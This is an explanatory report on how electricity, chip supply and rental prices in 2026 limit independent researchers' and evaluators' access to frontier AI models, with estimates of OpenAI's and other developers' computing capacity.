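# Energy and compute limits on frontier AI research and outside access to models

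## How electricity and computing power bear on who can study a model

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems currently available. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models and test them before release. University researchers, specialist non-profits, government institutes and firms considering buying the models also want to test them. Testing requires electricity and the same kind of chips used to train the models and serve paying customers. When chips or power are scarce, testing competes with those other uses. A common worry is that outsiders will lose out and models will be released without enough testing. But outsiders also face obstacles unrelated to these shortages, such as a developer refusing access, and the two kinds of obstacle are easy to confuse.

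### From electricity to tokens

*Compute* is the computing capacity used to train, run or test an AI system. Engineers measure it in chip-hours, money or FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Nearly all of it comes from specialised chips (GPUs) housed by the thousand in data centres. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) bases its estimates on a common type of server, which holds eight of Nvidia's H100 chips and draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, about as much as four or five household ovens. In ordinary use the server draws around 70 per cent of that maximum, and cooling and other building overheads add between 5 and 40 per cent to what it draws.

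Training comes first. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and keeps adjusting its *parameters*, the numbers that fix its behaviour. The text goes in as *tokens*, units of about three quarters of an English word. A rule of thumb puts the compute at six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

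An H100 GPU performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in practice. Ten thousand of them would take about seventeen days to perform 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would draw close to 13 megawatts at full load.

*Inference* means running the trained model to produce output. It takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a million tokens from the same model require 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, one thirty-millionth of the compute used to train it. Customers, researchers and testers all use inference, measured in tokens.

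Many tests now concern *agents*, models that work through many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent can use a million tokens on one test question, far more than a chatbot normally would, because it rereads its whole history at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the history is only 60,000 tokens long after 30 steps, but the model has read 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 60,000 = 930,000 tokens in total. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured token use by eight models on 500 real software-repair tasks. The agents used on average about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and input made up most of the cost. The totals were also hard to predict. The most expensive of four runs on a task typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases runs on the same task differed thirtyfold.

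The million-token task uses surprisingly little electricity. Oviedo and colleagues estimate a median of 0.31 watt-hours for an ordinary query with 300 tokens of output, and 3.91 for a long one with 5,000. At those rates, a million output tokens would take roughly 0.8 to 1 kilowatt-hour, or about six or seven minutes of an eight-chip server running at full capacity. The true figure may well be lower, because an agent's tokens are mostly input, which chips process in parallel with less energy. But the estimate leaves out the overhead of tools and long histories, which would raise it. Energy per token also varies with the workload. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports measurements in which larger batches of simultaneous requests and longer outputs could lower the energy per token even while the energy per request rose.

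*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists Anthropic's price for Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, as $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, compared with 10 and 40 cents for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A kilowatt-hour costs perhaps 10 or 20 cents, so electricity rarely prevents a single test. But it limits how many chips a data centre can run, which limits how many tokens all users together can have. An individual tester experiences the shortage, if at all, as a higher price, a queue or a usage cap.

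*Test-time compute* is the compute a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training. A model that can reason for longer or make more attempts tends to score higher, so a test result depends partly on how many tokens the tester could allow. The gain has limits. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each task by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents kept reopening the same files.

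### Whose computers the test runs on

Most of the leading models are closed. The developer keeps the parameters on machines it controls and lets outsiders use the model only through an *API*, an interface that takes their requests and returns the model's output. Toby Shevlane argues in *Structured Access* (2022) that a developer that keeps the model in the cloud can control what people do with it and stop them from modifying or copying it, but loses most of that control once the software runs on somebody else's hardware. Testers who use an API need no chips of their own, but every test depends on the developer's computers. The developer sets the price, decides which version users reach, and may impose a *rate limit*, a cap on how many requests or tokens a user may send in a given time. Outsiders cannot repeat a test once the developer retires the model.

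An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Nobody can limit how many requests testers send to their own copy or change the version they are studying, but they need chips to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that a model can be available without being accessible. They estimate that running DeepSeek v3, a large Chinese open-weight model, takes eight H200 chips, which cost about $256,000 at early-2025 prices, not including the servers. Renting is often easier, and small models run on a single chip or even a personal computer.

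Even specialists cannot run some tests of open models. OpenAI ran experiments to find out how dangerous a hostile user could make gpt-oss, its open-weight model, by training it further. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company asked outside assessors to review these experiments instead of repeating them because few organisations beyond the major laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise.

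### Who wants access, and for what

University researchers mostly want to find out how models work and whether published findings hold up. For this they need a model version that doesn't change, and often access to the model's internals. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* used interviews and a literature analysis to show that limited access to the relevant models often constrains research, but that the kind of access researchers need varies greatly by field.

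Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research check models for dangerous abilities and for signs that they might work against their developers' intentions, preferably before release. A few evaluators now work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that the team has six people, who get company hardware and office space but no access to the model's architecture.

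Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), run similar tests so that their governments know what to expect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites both as examples of deeper access but notes that outside access in general still depends on the developer's discretion. Regulators have the narrower task of establishing whether a developer has met a legal duty, with evidence that will survive a challenge. Business customers want to know whether a product does their job reliably at an acceptable cost, and they can usually find out by testing it on their own documents through the ordinary API. These checks matter because, as EqualAI head Miriam Vogel points out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, most people meet AI through banks and other companies that deploy it.

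All of these people study or inspect the model, which is different from using it as a research tool. A biologist who has Claude sort through gene data uses it as an instrument, whereas a researcher who studies Claude treats its output as evidence about Claude. Both use the same tokens, but their needs differ. The biologist can switch to a cheaper rival and may be content with the existing safeguards. The researcher cannot substitute another model, may need the safeguards off, and needs a developer that will tolerate unwelcome findings. DIGIT reported that Anthropic offered up to 50 scientific projects as much as $30,000 each in credits for 2026. Such an offer subsidises use of the model but adds little scrutiny of it, beyond any mistakes the biologists happen to notice.

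### Five limits on a test

When a test does not happen, it helps to ask what single change would have let it go ahead.

Sometimes research on a model is limited by *physical capacity*, and the remedy is more machines. For example, a university team may have money, an open-weight model and a free summer, but need 64 chips at once when every cloud supplier has rented out its stock until autumn. Cases that money can't solve are probably rare, because a buyer can usually outbid someone else, so a single buyer experiences a market-wide shortage as a higher price.

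*Price* is the obstacle when computing power is available but the tester cannot pay for it. For example, a doctoral student might want to run a set of agent tasks eight times on a model that anyone can buy access to. She could start this afternoon, but the runs would cost $20,000 and she has $2,000. Testers also have costs other than compute. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp carries out evaluations, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require him to buy information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

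More chips or money can't always make an evaluation faster. Suppose an evaluator has free tokens and the developer's full cooperation, but the model goes on sale on Friday and each attempt at the test takes an agent four days. A thousand extra chips would let more attempts run in parallel but would hardly shorten any single attempt, because a model produces its output one token at a time.

Even when compute is plentiful, outside evaluators may still need the developer's permission. An evaluator may have the budget, time and secure office to test a version of the model without its trained refusals, but the developer can decline without giving a reason. In its November 2026 terms for Apollo Research, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI promises the tools and compute for independent testing. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't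 look independent at all* (2026) objects that under the same arrangement OpenAI can withhold information and chooses which employees the assessors may speak to.

Security concerns can prevent a test that both the developer and outside researchers want. A developer might gladly let a university examine a model's parameters, but both agree not to risk it because a capable thief could copy them from the university's computers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, think safeguards can probably address most such risks, such as having testers work through a restricted interface or on the developer's premises. These safeguards take up the time of the developer's staff, which is also scarce.

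In practice, developers tend to have mixed reasons for refusing outsiders access or information. The Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, carried by Boston 25 News, reports that redactions kept METR from giving its more detailed estimates of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up. It also reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions because the details were "commercially sensitive" and might show others how to go faster. The first reason serves the company's own interest, and the second is at least partly about security. The reasons for rate limits are just as hard to tell from outside. A developer may cap use because its servers are full, because it prefers to keep them for customers, or because it fears somebody will copy the model's behaviour by mass querying.

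Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that short testing windows, limited API access and expensive benchmarks (fixed, reusable sets of test tasks) all feel "downstream" of companies granting access voluntarily. That seems right for the testing windows and API limits. Voluntary access explains less about the student with $2,000, who is studying a model that anyone can already pay to use.

### The claim and what would count against it

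The worry about outsiders and compute is older than agents. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) raised it for universities, which might lose the means to scrutinise what industry builds. The Hugging Face article of 2026 extends it to the cost of testing itself, and concludes that this cost helps decide who gets to evaluate powerful systems at all. Laid out in full, the argument runs:

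1. Compute is scarce.
2. Good tests need ever more of it.
3. Outsiders cannot get it.
4. Therefore models receive less scrutiny than they should.

Idle chips, falling rents and data centres that get their power on schedule would be ordinary market evidence against scarcity. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that serving a billion queries a day takes 0.7 gigawatt-hours. On the same figures, an outside campaign of 10,000 tasks of a million tokens each would need very roughly 10 to 13 megawatt-hours, less than 2 per cent of that day's energy. So even in a real shortage, a developer could make room for outside testing if it chose to.

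AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes evaluations that are getting longer and more expensive while quicker releases leave less time to run them. Cheaper methods that reach the same verdict would ease this problem, and AISI itself offers one, a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. The Hugging Face article reports that researchers cut the compute for one well-known set of fixed questions 100- to 200-fold and left the ranking of models nearly unchanged, though tests of agents shrink far less. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops between 9- and 900-fold a year. Cottier concludes that testers should not simply wait for prices to fall, because by the time the test is cheap, the ability is cheap for everybody. A test meant to give warning has to be run earlier, at the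 higher price.

Some developers pay outside testers or supply their compute. OpenAI offers its assessors money or API credits, and METR, which accepts no compensation, uses tokens that the companies supply. But these are a few invited organisations, and their tokens come from the companies they are testing. The premise that outsiders cannot get compute would be weaker if developers routinely paid, or if testers had credits left over.

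The conclusion in the last line needs its own defence, because it follows only if compute is the first limit testers reach. If testers had all the tokens they wanted and still wrote thin reports for lack of time or documents, that would be evidence that compute is not the main problem. Some scrutiny needs little compute. For one of its reports of November 2026, METR relied on internal data that Anthropic supplied over about eleven weeks and on interviews with staff. "Less than they should" also assumes some standard for how much is enough. The most direct check is to run the same test again with far more compute. If the larger run finds nothing new, the claim is much weaker. If it reveals a danger that the smaller run missed, somebody has to explain why outsiders could run only the smaller one.

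## The shortage of 2026: grid connections, chips and rental prices

In 2026 the companies that build and run AI models ran short of grid connections, chips and memory at the same time. Outside researchers and evaluators, who mostly rent chips or buy tokens, were affected indirectly.

### How much electricity data centres use

The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and projected that they would use about 945 by 2030. Steady growth between those two figures would put 2025 at roughly 475. AI accounts for only part of this electricity use, because the figures cover all data centres, including those that store photographs and run payroll software.

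A share that small can still overwhelm a local grid, because data centres cluster. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, expects peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, including 30 gigawatts from data centres, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

The newest sites are also far bigger than the older ones. The Vanguard USA cites a Harvard-led study in which 403 very large ("hyperscale") American data centres used about 82 terawatt-hours in a year, an average draw of 23 megawatts each. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, ranked xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest operating AI site in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. Oracle had by then delivered six of the eight buildings on a Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. Epoch estimates their capacity at 618 megawatts (Kern,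 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). A grid operator must check whether its lines and power stations can supply a customer of that size before connecting it.

### The Texas pause

Texas stopped that check on 3 August 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the state's main grid and said no project could move forward until the audit was complete. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) put the connection requests at about 474 gigawatts, roughly 90 per cent of them from data centres. That is more than five times the grid's record peak demand of 91 gigawatts, reached on 22 July, which Casper (2026) reports in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*.

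Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission of Texas, said of the queue in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here," Kern reports. A place in the queue used to cost little, and a developer could apply at several sites while planning to build at one. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, now requires applicants to prove that they control the land, to pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and to disclose duplicate requests within Texas. The data-centre part of the queue comes to about 427 gigawatts, some 45 times the average draw of all 403 hyperscale sites in the Harvard-led study, which suggests how inflated the queue is.

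So the queue is poor evidence of how much power AI companies need, and regulators had little other information. The commission had earlier asked 377 data-centre firms about their water and power use, and only 28 replied, according to Jacobs, in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. Projects that didn't answer the later audit would lose their chance of a connection, and by early December 95 per cent had responded. But KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that when the grid operator, ERCOT, asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers, only six were open to this.

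The pause affected a new procedure called Batch Zero, in which ERCOT planned to study the first group of large users together rather than one by one, and tell each how much power it could have. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a set of slides for state legislators, lists about 205 gigawatts of requests as eligible at the end of July and shows that the study allocates power year by year from 2028 to 2032. The pause delayed decisions about power that most of these projects would not have received until 2028 at the earliest, so it can't explain why chips were hard to rent in the spring of 2026.

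A smaller number of projects were much closer to switching on. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) reports that ERCOT asked permission to keep six large users in its August stability checks and up to seventeen in the November round, so that they would not lose time while waiting. Passing those checks alone would not have let them connect. ERCOT expected the verification to take several months but less than nine. It missed its August deadline for sorting projects into categories and issued conditional classifications in September. According to its *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026), ERCOT did not ask to move the 9 April 2027 deadline for the study's results, because it didn't yet know whether it would have to.

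The order also left gaps. About 50 Texas counties, including El Paso, lie outside ERCOT's grid, and National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) noted that the order might not apply to projects there or to sites that run only on their own generators. Chevron has a 20-year deal to supply Microsoft with 2.67 gigawatts from a West Texas gas plant that needs no grid connection. But Kern puts the plant's first power in 2028, and Chevron had not yet made its final investment decision. RBC Capital Markets counts about 38 gigawatts of announced gas plants of this kind in Texas, several without a customer.

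In September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data-centre projects. This narrowed the gap because gas turbines need an air permit even when they aren't connected to the grid. The second pause ended in practice on 16 November, after ERCOT collected the projects' answers but before it published any findings. The first permit afterwards appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project.

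By then Abbott had lost his re-election bid to Gina Hinojosa. CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says* reports that she has promised her own moratorium once she takes office in January. In early December, grid approvals were still waiting for the audit, which ERCOT planned to finish by 10 December and the commission planned to discuss a week later. A developer with a funded project has therefore faced one pause with no published standard for getting through it, and may face another before the first has had much effect.

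### What an hour on a chip costs in electricity

Companies compete hard for power, but they pay surprisingly little for it compared with what they pay for chips. Take one H100 for one hour. On Oviedo and colleagues' figures for an eight-chip server's maximum draw, its ordinary load and the building's overheads, one chip's share is

10.2 ÷ 8 × 0.7 × (1.05 to 1.40) ≈ 0.94 to 1.25 kilowatt-hours.

The electricity to run one chip for an hour costs 8 to 11 cents at an industrial tariff of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, a plausible American figure. If the chip rents for $2.50 an hour, electricity makes up 3 to 5 per cent of the price. A chip running at full power in a badly cooled building uses only about 16 cents' worth an hour. If the tariff doubled, the owner could cover the added cost in the ordinary case by charging about ten cents more an hour.

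Cottier and colleagues reached a similar figure in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), where energy made up 2 to 6 per cent of the cost of developing models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4. Those models are now old, and the total included researchers' pay as well as hardware, so the two percentages aren't quite comparable. But both are small enough that electricity costs are unlikely to determine who can afford to do research.

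Waiting for a grid connection is much more expensive than paying extra for electricity. If each H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts of capacity, enough for its full draw plus 20 per cent for cooling, a megawatt supports around 650 of them. Rented at $2.50 an hour each, they would bring in about $14 million a year, and their electricity would cost about $0.5 million. If the owner could start a year earlier by running generators that made power at three times the grid tariff, the extra cost would be about $1.1 million, compared with $14 million in rent. Rent isn't profit, and an owner who hasn't bought the chips yet loses less by waiting. Still, the difference explains why a company would rather burn expensive gas than wait for cheap grid electricity.

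### Memory, packaging and servers

A data center with a grid connection still needs chips, and chip production depends on several industries that cannot expand quickly. An AI chip can process data far faster than ordinary computer memory can supply it. Manufacturers get around this with high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Joining the stacks to the processor is a delicate job called advanced packaging, and the Taiwanese company TSMC does much of it. A shortage of either memory or packaging capacity limits how many finished products manufacturers can ship, even when they have plenty of processors. New production lines take years to build, so a buyer who offers more money mostly gets chips that would have gone to someone else.

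*The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, listed tight supplies of TSMC's most advanced processor wafers, high-bandwidth memory, and the ordinary kinds of memory that every server also needs. SemiAnalysis used its own model to project that contract prices for two common types of ordinary memory would reach roughly four and five times their year-earlier levels in the first quarter of 2026. Making high-bandwidth memory worsens the shortage of ordinary memory, since manufacturers produce both on much the same lines and each line they convert leaves less capacity for ordinary memory.

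High server prices caused part of the shortage. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers raised their prices by much more than their component costs had risen, and that some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters because the expected returns no longer looked high enough. Those clusters could physically have been built, but someone trying to rent chips in March could not have distinguished this from a physical shortage, because there was nothing to rent in either case.

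### What happened to rental prices

The price of an hour on a chip depends on the type of chip, the length of the contract and how many chips the customer wants. The best-documented series is SemiAnalysis's index of one-year contracts for the H100, which rose 38 per cent, from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. The 65-cent increase was around six to eight times the chip's total hourly electricity cost.

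Some customers renewed their H100 rentals at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some signed for four more years. Most people in the business had expected the rent on the H100, which dates from 2022, to fall as Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips arrived.

Rental prices for Blackwell chips rose faster. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* cites the Ornn Compute Price Index, which put the spot price, for rentals without a long commitment, at $4.08 an hour in the spring, up from $2.75 two months earlier. That may understate the market price, since SemiAnalysis describes customers competing to pay $14 an hour for spot Blackwells on Amazon's cloud.

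Small customers often could not find chips to rent at any advertised price. When SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 H100s or slightly newer H200s, half the providers it asked were sold out. Companies had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. According to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by The Decoder, CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, raised prices by more than 20 per cent in late 2025 and began requiring smaller customers to sign three-year contracts instead of one-year ones.

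Most of these figures come from people who benefit from a shortage. SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps AI companies find chips to rent, so it has an interest in a busy market, and some of its anecdotes come from deals it was arranging. However, it surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers and checks their answers against actual transactions, which is better than relying on prices listed on websites. The Bank of America analysts' expectation that demand will exceed supply until at least 2029 is a forecast, and their bank has good reason to follow the industry closely. Epoch AI has less to sell. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the rise in hourly prices at about 30 per cent for the year to 20 May, although it may rely on some of the same indices.

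The evidence that prices rose in the spring therefore looks solid, though the exact size of the rise is less certain. December prices are much harder to estimate, because none of these readings is later than May. SemiAnalysis also expected large clusters of a newer Blackwell model, the GB300, to come online throughout 2026, and listed them among the things that could relieve the shortage if demand didn't absorb them first.

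### Whether power or chips set the limit

People in the industry disagree about which shortage matters more. J.J. Kardwell, who runs the cloud company Vultr, told the Wall Street Journal that the causes were slow hardware deliveries, slow construction and other customers having already claimed the power available through 2026. SemiAnalysis puts more weight on chips and memory.

Unused chips piling up while every data center with electricity fills at once would suggest that power is the tighter limit, and finished data centers standing half empty would suggest that chips are, but companies don't publish figures on either. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025 and that only 12 to 16 million were running. The gap comes from Epoch's assumption that a chip takes one or two quarters to go from sale to use, not from a count of idle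 chips, so it doesn't show that chips were waiting for power. CoreWeave said its installation time fell from about three months to a matter of weeks during 2025, so it, at least, doesn't seem to have been held up by a lack of electricity.

The long life of the H100 also suggests that the main constraint is chips rather than power. An owner who is short of power has reason to replace old chips with Blackwells, which do more computing per watt. Owners who renew their H100s for years probably can't get enough new servers or can't justify the price. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the newest machines often need liquid cooling and won't fit into every older building.

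Epoch AI argues in a separate essay that power need not be the bottleneck in the United States in the longer term. Electricity is such a small part of a data centre's cost that developers can pay well over the usual rate for it, so they can use sources that would be too expensive for a steelworks, such as on-site gas generators or solar panels with batteries. The $14 million example above shows why that is plausible. It is more doubtful that developers can get this power quickly. Paying more doesn't bring Chevron's plant forward from 2028, SemiAnalysis lists gas turbines among the products whose prices the AI boom has driven up, and the Texas case showed that a governor can delay an off-grid plant by withholding its permit.

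Another proposal is for data centres to cut their consumption during the few hottest or coldest hours of the year. Operators build enough grid capacity for those hours, and much of it sits idle the rest of the time. With those cuts, the grid could take many more data centres without new power stations. Norris and colleagues estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that American grids could absorb about 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25 per cent of their annual consumption. An H100 renting at $2.50 an hour would lose about 22 hours a year, or $55 out of nearly $22,000 in rent.

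A customer in the middle of a long training run, or one who has promised hospitals an uninterrupted service, won't want to switch off in a heatwave. Only some of the work can move to another site or wait until evening. Regulators are moving toward interruptible service anyway. Senate Bill 6 makes large new users in Texas accept disconnection in an emergency. In November PJM asked the federal energy regulator to approve a "non-firm" grid service, which doesn't guarantee power at all times, and a 12-month connection process that PJM says should be twice as fast as the current one. But PJM does not expect to open the first round of applications until late November 2027, so the first studies under the new process would finish around the end of 2028.

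Limited supplies of chips and servers, together with a sudden jump in demand from AI agents, seem to explain the 2026 shortage better than limited power does. Power could well become the tighter limit later if local opposition keeps growing or the new rules arrive late.

### Who goes without first

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half. The rest ran things like advertising systems, video generators and smaller companies' models. But Epoch considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of the tight market, because they were adding capacity faster than the industry as a whole.

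They can also outbid almost anyone. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 site, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. For Colossus 1 alone, $15 billion a year would be about $5.70 per H100 per hour, more than twice the one-year contract rate in March. The real figure is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch suspects that Anthropic paid a large premium.

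The way cloud companies sell computing capacity determines which customers lose out first. SemiAnalysis divides the market by contract length. AI developers dominate the four- and five-year deals, which cover tens of thousands of chips each and help cloud companies borrow money to build. Smaller AI companies mostly sign for one to three years. Much of the remaining capacity goes to customers who rent by the hour or for a few weeks. In 2026 the big developers also renewed contracts for their older chips and sought shorter contracts, so less capacity became available to other customers.

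University groups and small evaluators usually want short rentals of a few chips, which are the first to disappear in a shortage. Renting one eight-chip server for two weeks to test an open-weight model costs about $6,300 at $2.35 per chip-hour. If the only provider with a free server requires a three-year contract, the total at the same rate is about $494,000. The longer minimum contract hurts this customer far more than a 38 per cent price rise, which would have added less than $2,000 to the two-week rental. Some large providers stopped renting out single servers.

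Providers of hourly rentals tend to post a fixed price and change it only occasionally, so when demand jumps, the machines run out before the price goes up. A researcher can find an affordable rate listed but no chip available. Flexible customers can try companies that specialise in short rentals, such as Runpod and Lambda, and SemiAnalysis heard of customers subletting spare parts of their own clusters. Researchers whose models fit on older or smaller chips have more options still.

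For people who test closed models through an API, the shortage instead appeared as changes to usage limits and billing. The Decoder points out that raising prices is risky for developers competing for customers. Many limited use instead. In late March, Anthropic adjusted how much its subscribers could use in one session and temporarily doubled the allowance at quiet times of day. GitHub put new limits on its coding assistant in April, citing heavy use. OpenAI began charging businesses for its coding agent by the token instead of by the message, which made long agent runs more expensive relative to short questions.

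Service also became less reliable. The Claude API was available 98.95 per cent of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, according to the Wall Street Journal. That means nearly 23 hours of downtime, compared with about 13 minutes at the 99.99 per cent that established cloud companies usually achieve. A chatbot user can repeat a question later, but an evaluator whose agent has been working on one task since the previous evening may have to discard the attempt and pay for another.

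## OpenAI's computers: how a developer divides them between research, training and customers

Even the largest AI developers, which can outbid almost anyone for chips, run short of computing capacity. On 10 September 2026, a week after launching its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI stopped selling new subscriptions to its $200-a-month ChatGPT plan. Osmonbekov (2026), in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*, reports that demand for Astra had exceeded the company's capacity and that OpenAI chose this plan because it puts the most strain on its systems. OpenAI had paused sign-ups for a cheaper plan for the same reason in November 2023. Its capacity grew more than ninefold over the next two years, but its products also needed more computing power. Astra can operate a computer for the user, and it uses up subscribers' allowances faster than the previous flagship model did.

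The way a developer divides its chips determines how much computing power is left for research, safety work and outside testers. OpenAI is the easiest to follow because it is the only leading developer that has published its total capacity year by year.

### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI measures its computing capacity in electrical power. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), gives 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025. She says annualised revenue grew almost in step, from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion, and concludes that more compute would have brought in more customers and revenue. She may be right, but revenue also pays for compute, so the two would rise together even if compute had never limited sales.

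Power figures alone don't show how much computing a company can do, because newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the research group converts gigawatts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same combined peak speed. OpenAI rents nearly all its hardware, mostly Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts. Epoch therefore assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had sold half a quarter to two quarters earlier, which allows time for installation. It then divides the added power among the chip types.

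An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, counting its share of the server and other computing equipment. A GB200, one of the newer Blackwell chips, needs about 2,090 watts but has 2.53 times the H100's peak speed. So a megawatt supports:

- H100s: 1,000,000 ÷ 1,453 ≈ 690 H100-equivalents
- GB200s: 1,000,000 ÷ 2,090 × 2.53 ≈ 1,210 H100-equivalents

OpenAI's electrical power roughly tripled each year while its computing capacity roughly quadrupled, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025.

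Epoch gives a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million for the last figure. Much of the uncertainty is about what OpenAI meant by 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch thinks the figure covers only computing equipment, but gives a one-in-ten chance that it includes cooling and other building loads, which would leave less power for chips. Outsiders also don't know exactly how many Blackwells were running by December. As a check, Epoch made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025 and typical rental prices, and got 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for 2024, when the cloud bill gives about 506,000 and the power figure gives 384,000.

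The estimate uses the chips' theoretical peak speed, so it counts idle chips the same as busy ones. It probably also leaves out the machines Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models to its own customers, which could add as much as a quarter to the estimate.

Epoch AI cites testimony in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put the company's compute spending for 2026 at $50 billion, about three times the 2025 figure. Epoch expects capacity to more than triple because chips of the same speed keep getting cheaper. Osmonbekov also lists plans for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and 10 gigawatts of custom chips developed with Broadcom. Together they come to nearly fourteen times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, though much work remains between signing an agreement and running a data centre.

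### The four other large developers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) compares OpenAI with four rivals as of the end of 2025, using figures that cover research, training and inference.

| Developer | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chip stock and a guess at DeepMind's share |
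| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A leaked OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chip stock and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements about its Memphis sites |

The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. Google probably owns more AI chips than any other company, but it rents many of them out and uses others for advertising and search. Epoch thinks DeepMind had between a third and two-thirds of Google's total, but admits that the estimate involves a lot of guesswork. Meta is similarly hard to estimate because the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users also need huge numbers of chips.

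The figure for Anthropic is based on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. As a competitor, OpenAI isn't an ideal source. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power as OpenAI, but its reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Both could be right if Anthropic expanded late in the year or paid less per chip. A lower price per chip is plausible because Anthropic makes heavy use of Amazon's and Google's own chips. Epoch also estimated that Amazon sites that appear to serve Anthropic have at least 500,000 H100-equivalents, so a total of around a million is believable.

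Ownership affects what a developer can do in a shortage. If Google's management wants DeepMind to have more compute, it can move chips from another part of the company. OpenAI and Anthropic have to sign another contract or take chips from one of their own teams.

### Research took most of the money in 2024

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from press reports on documents that the company had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was only part of that year's cost, because OpenAI was spreading the cost over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion, for a total of roughly $5 billion on research and training. The documents dated from September, so the last quarter was a projection.

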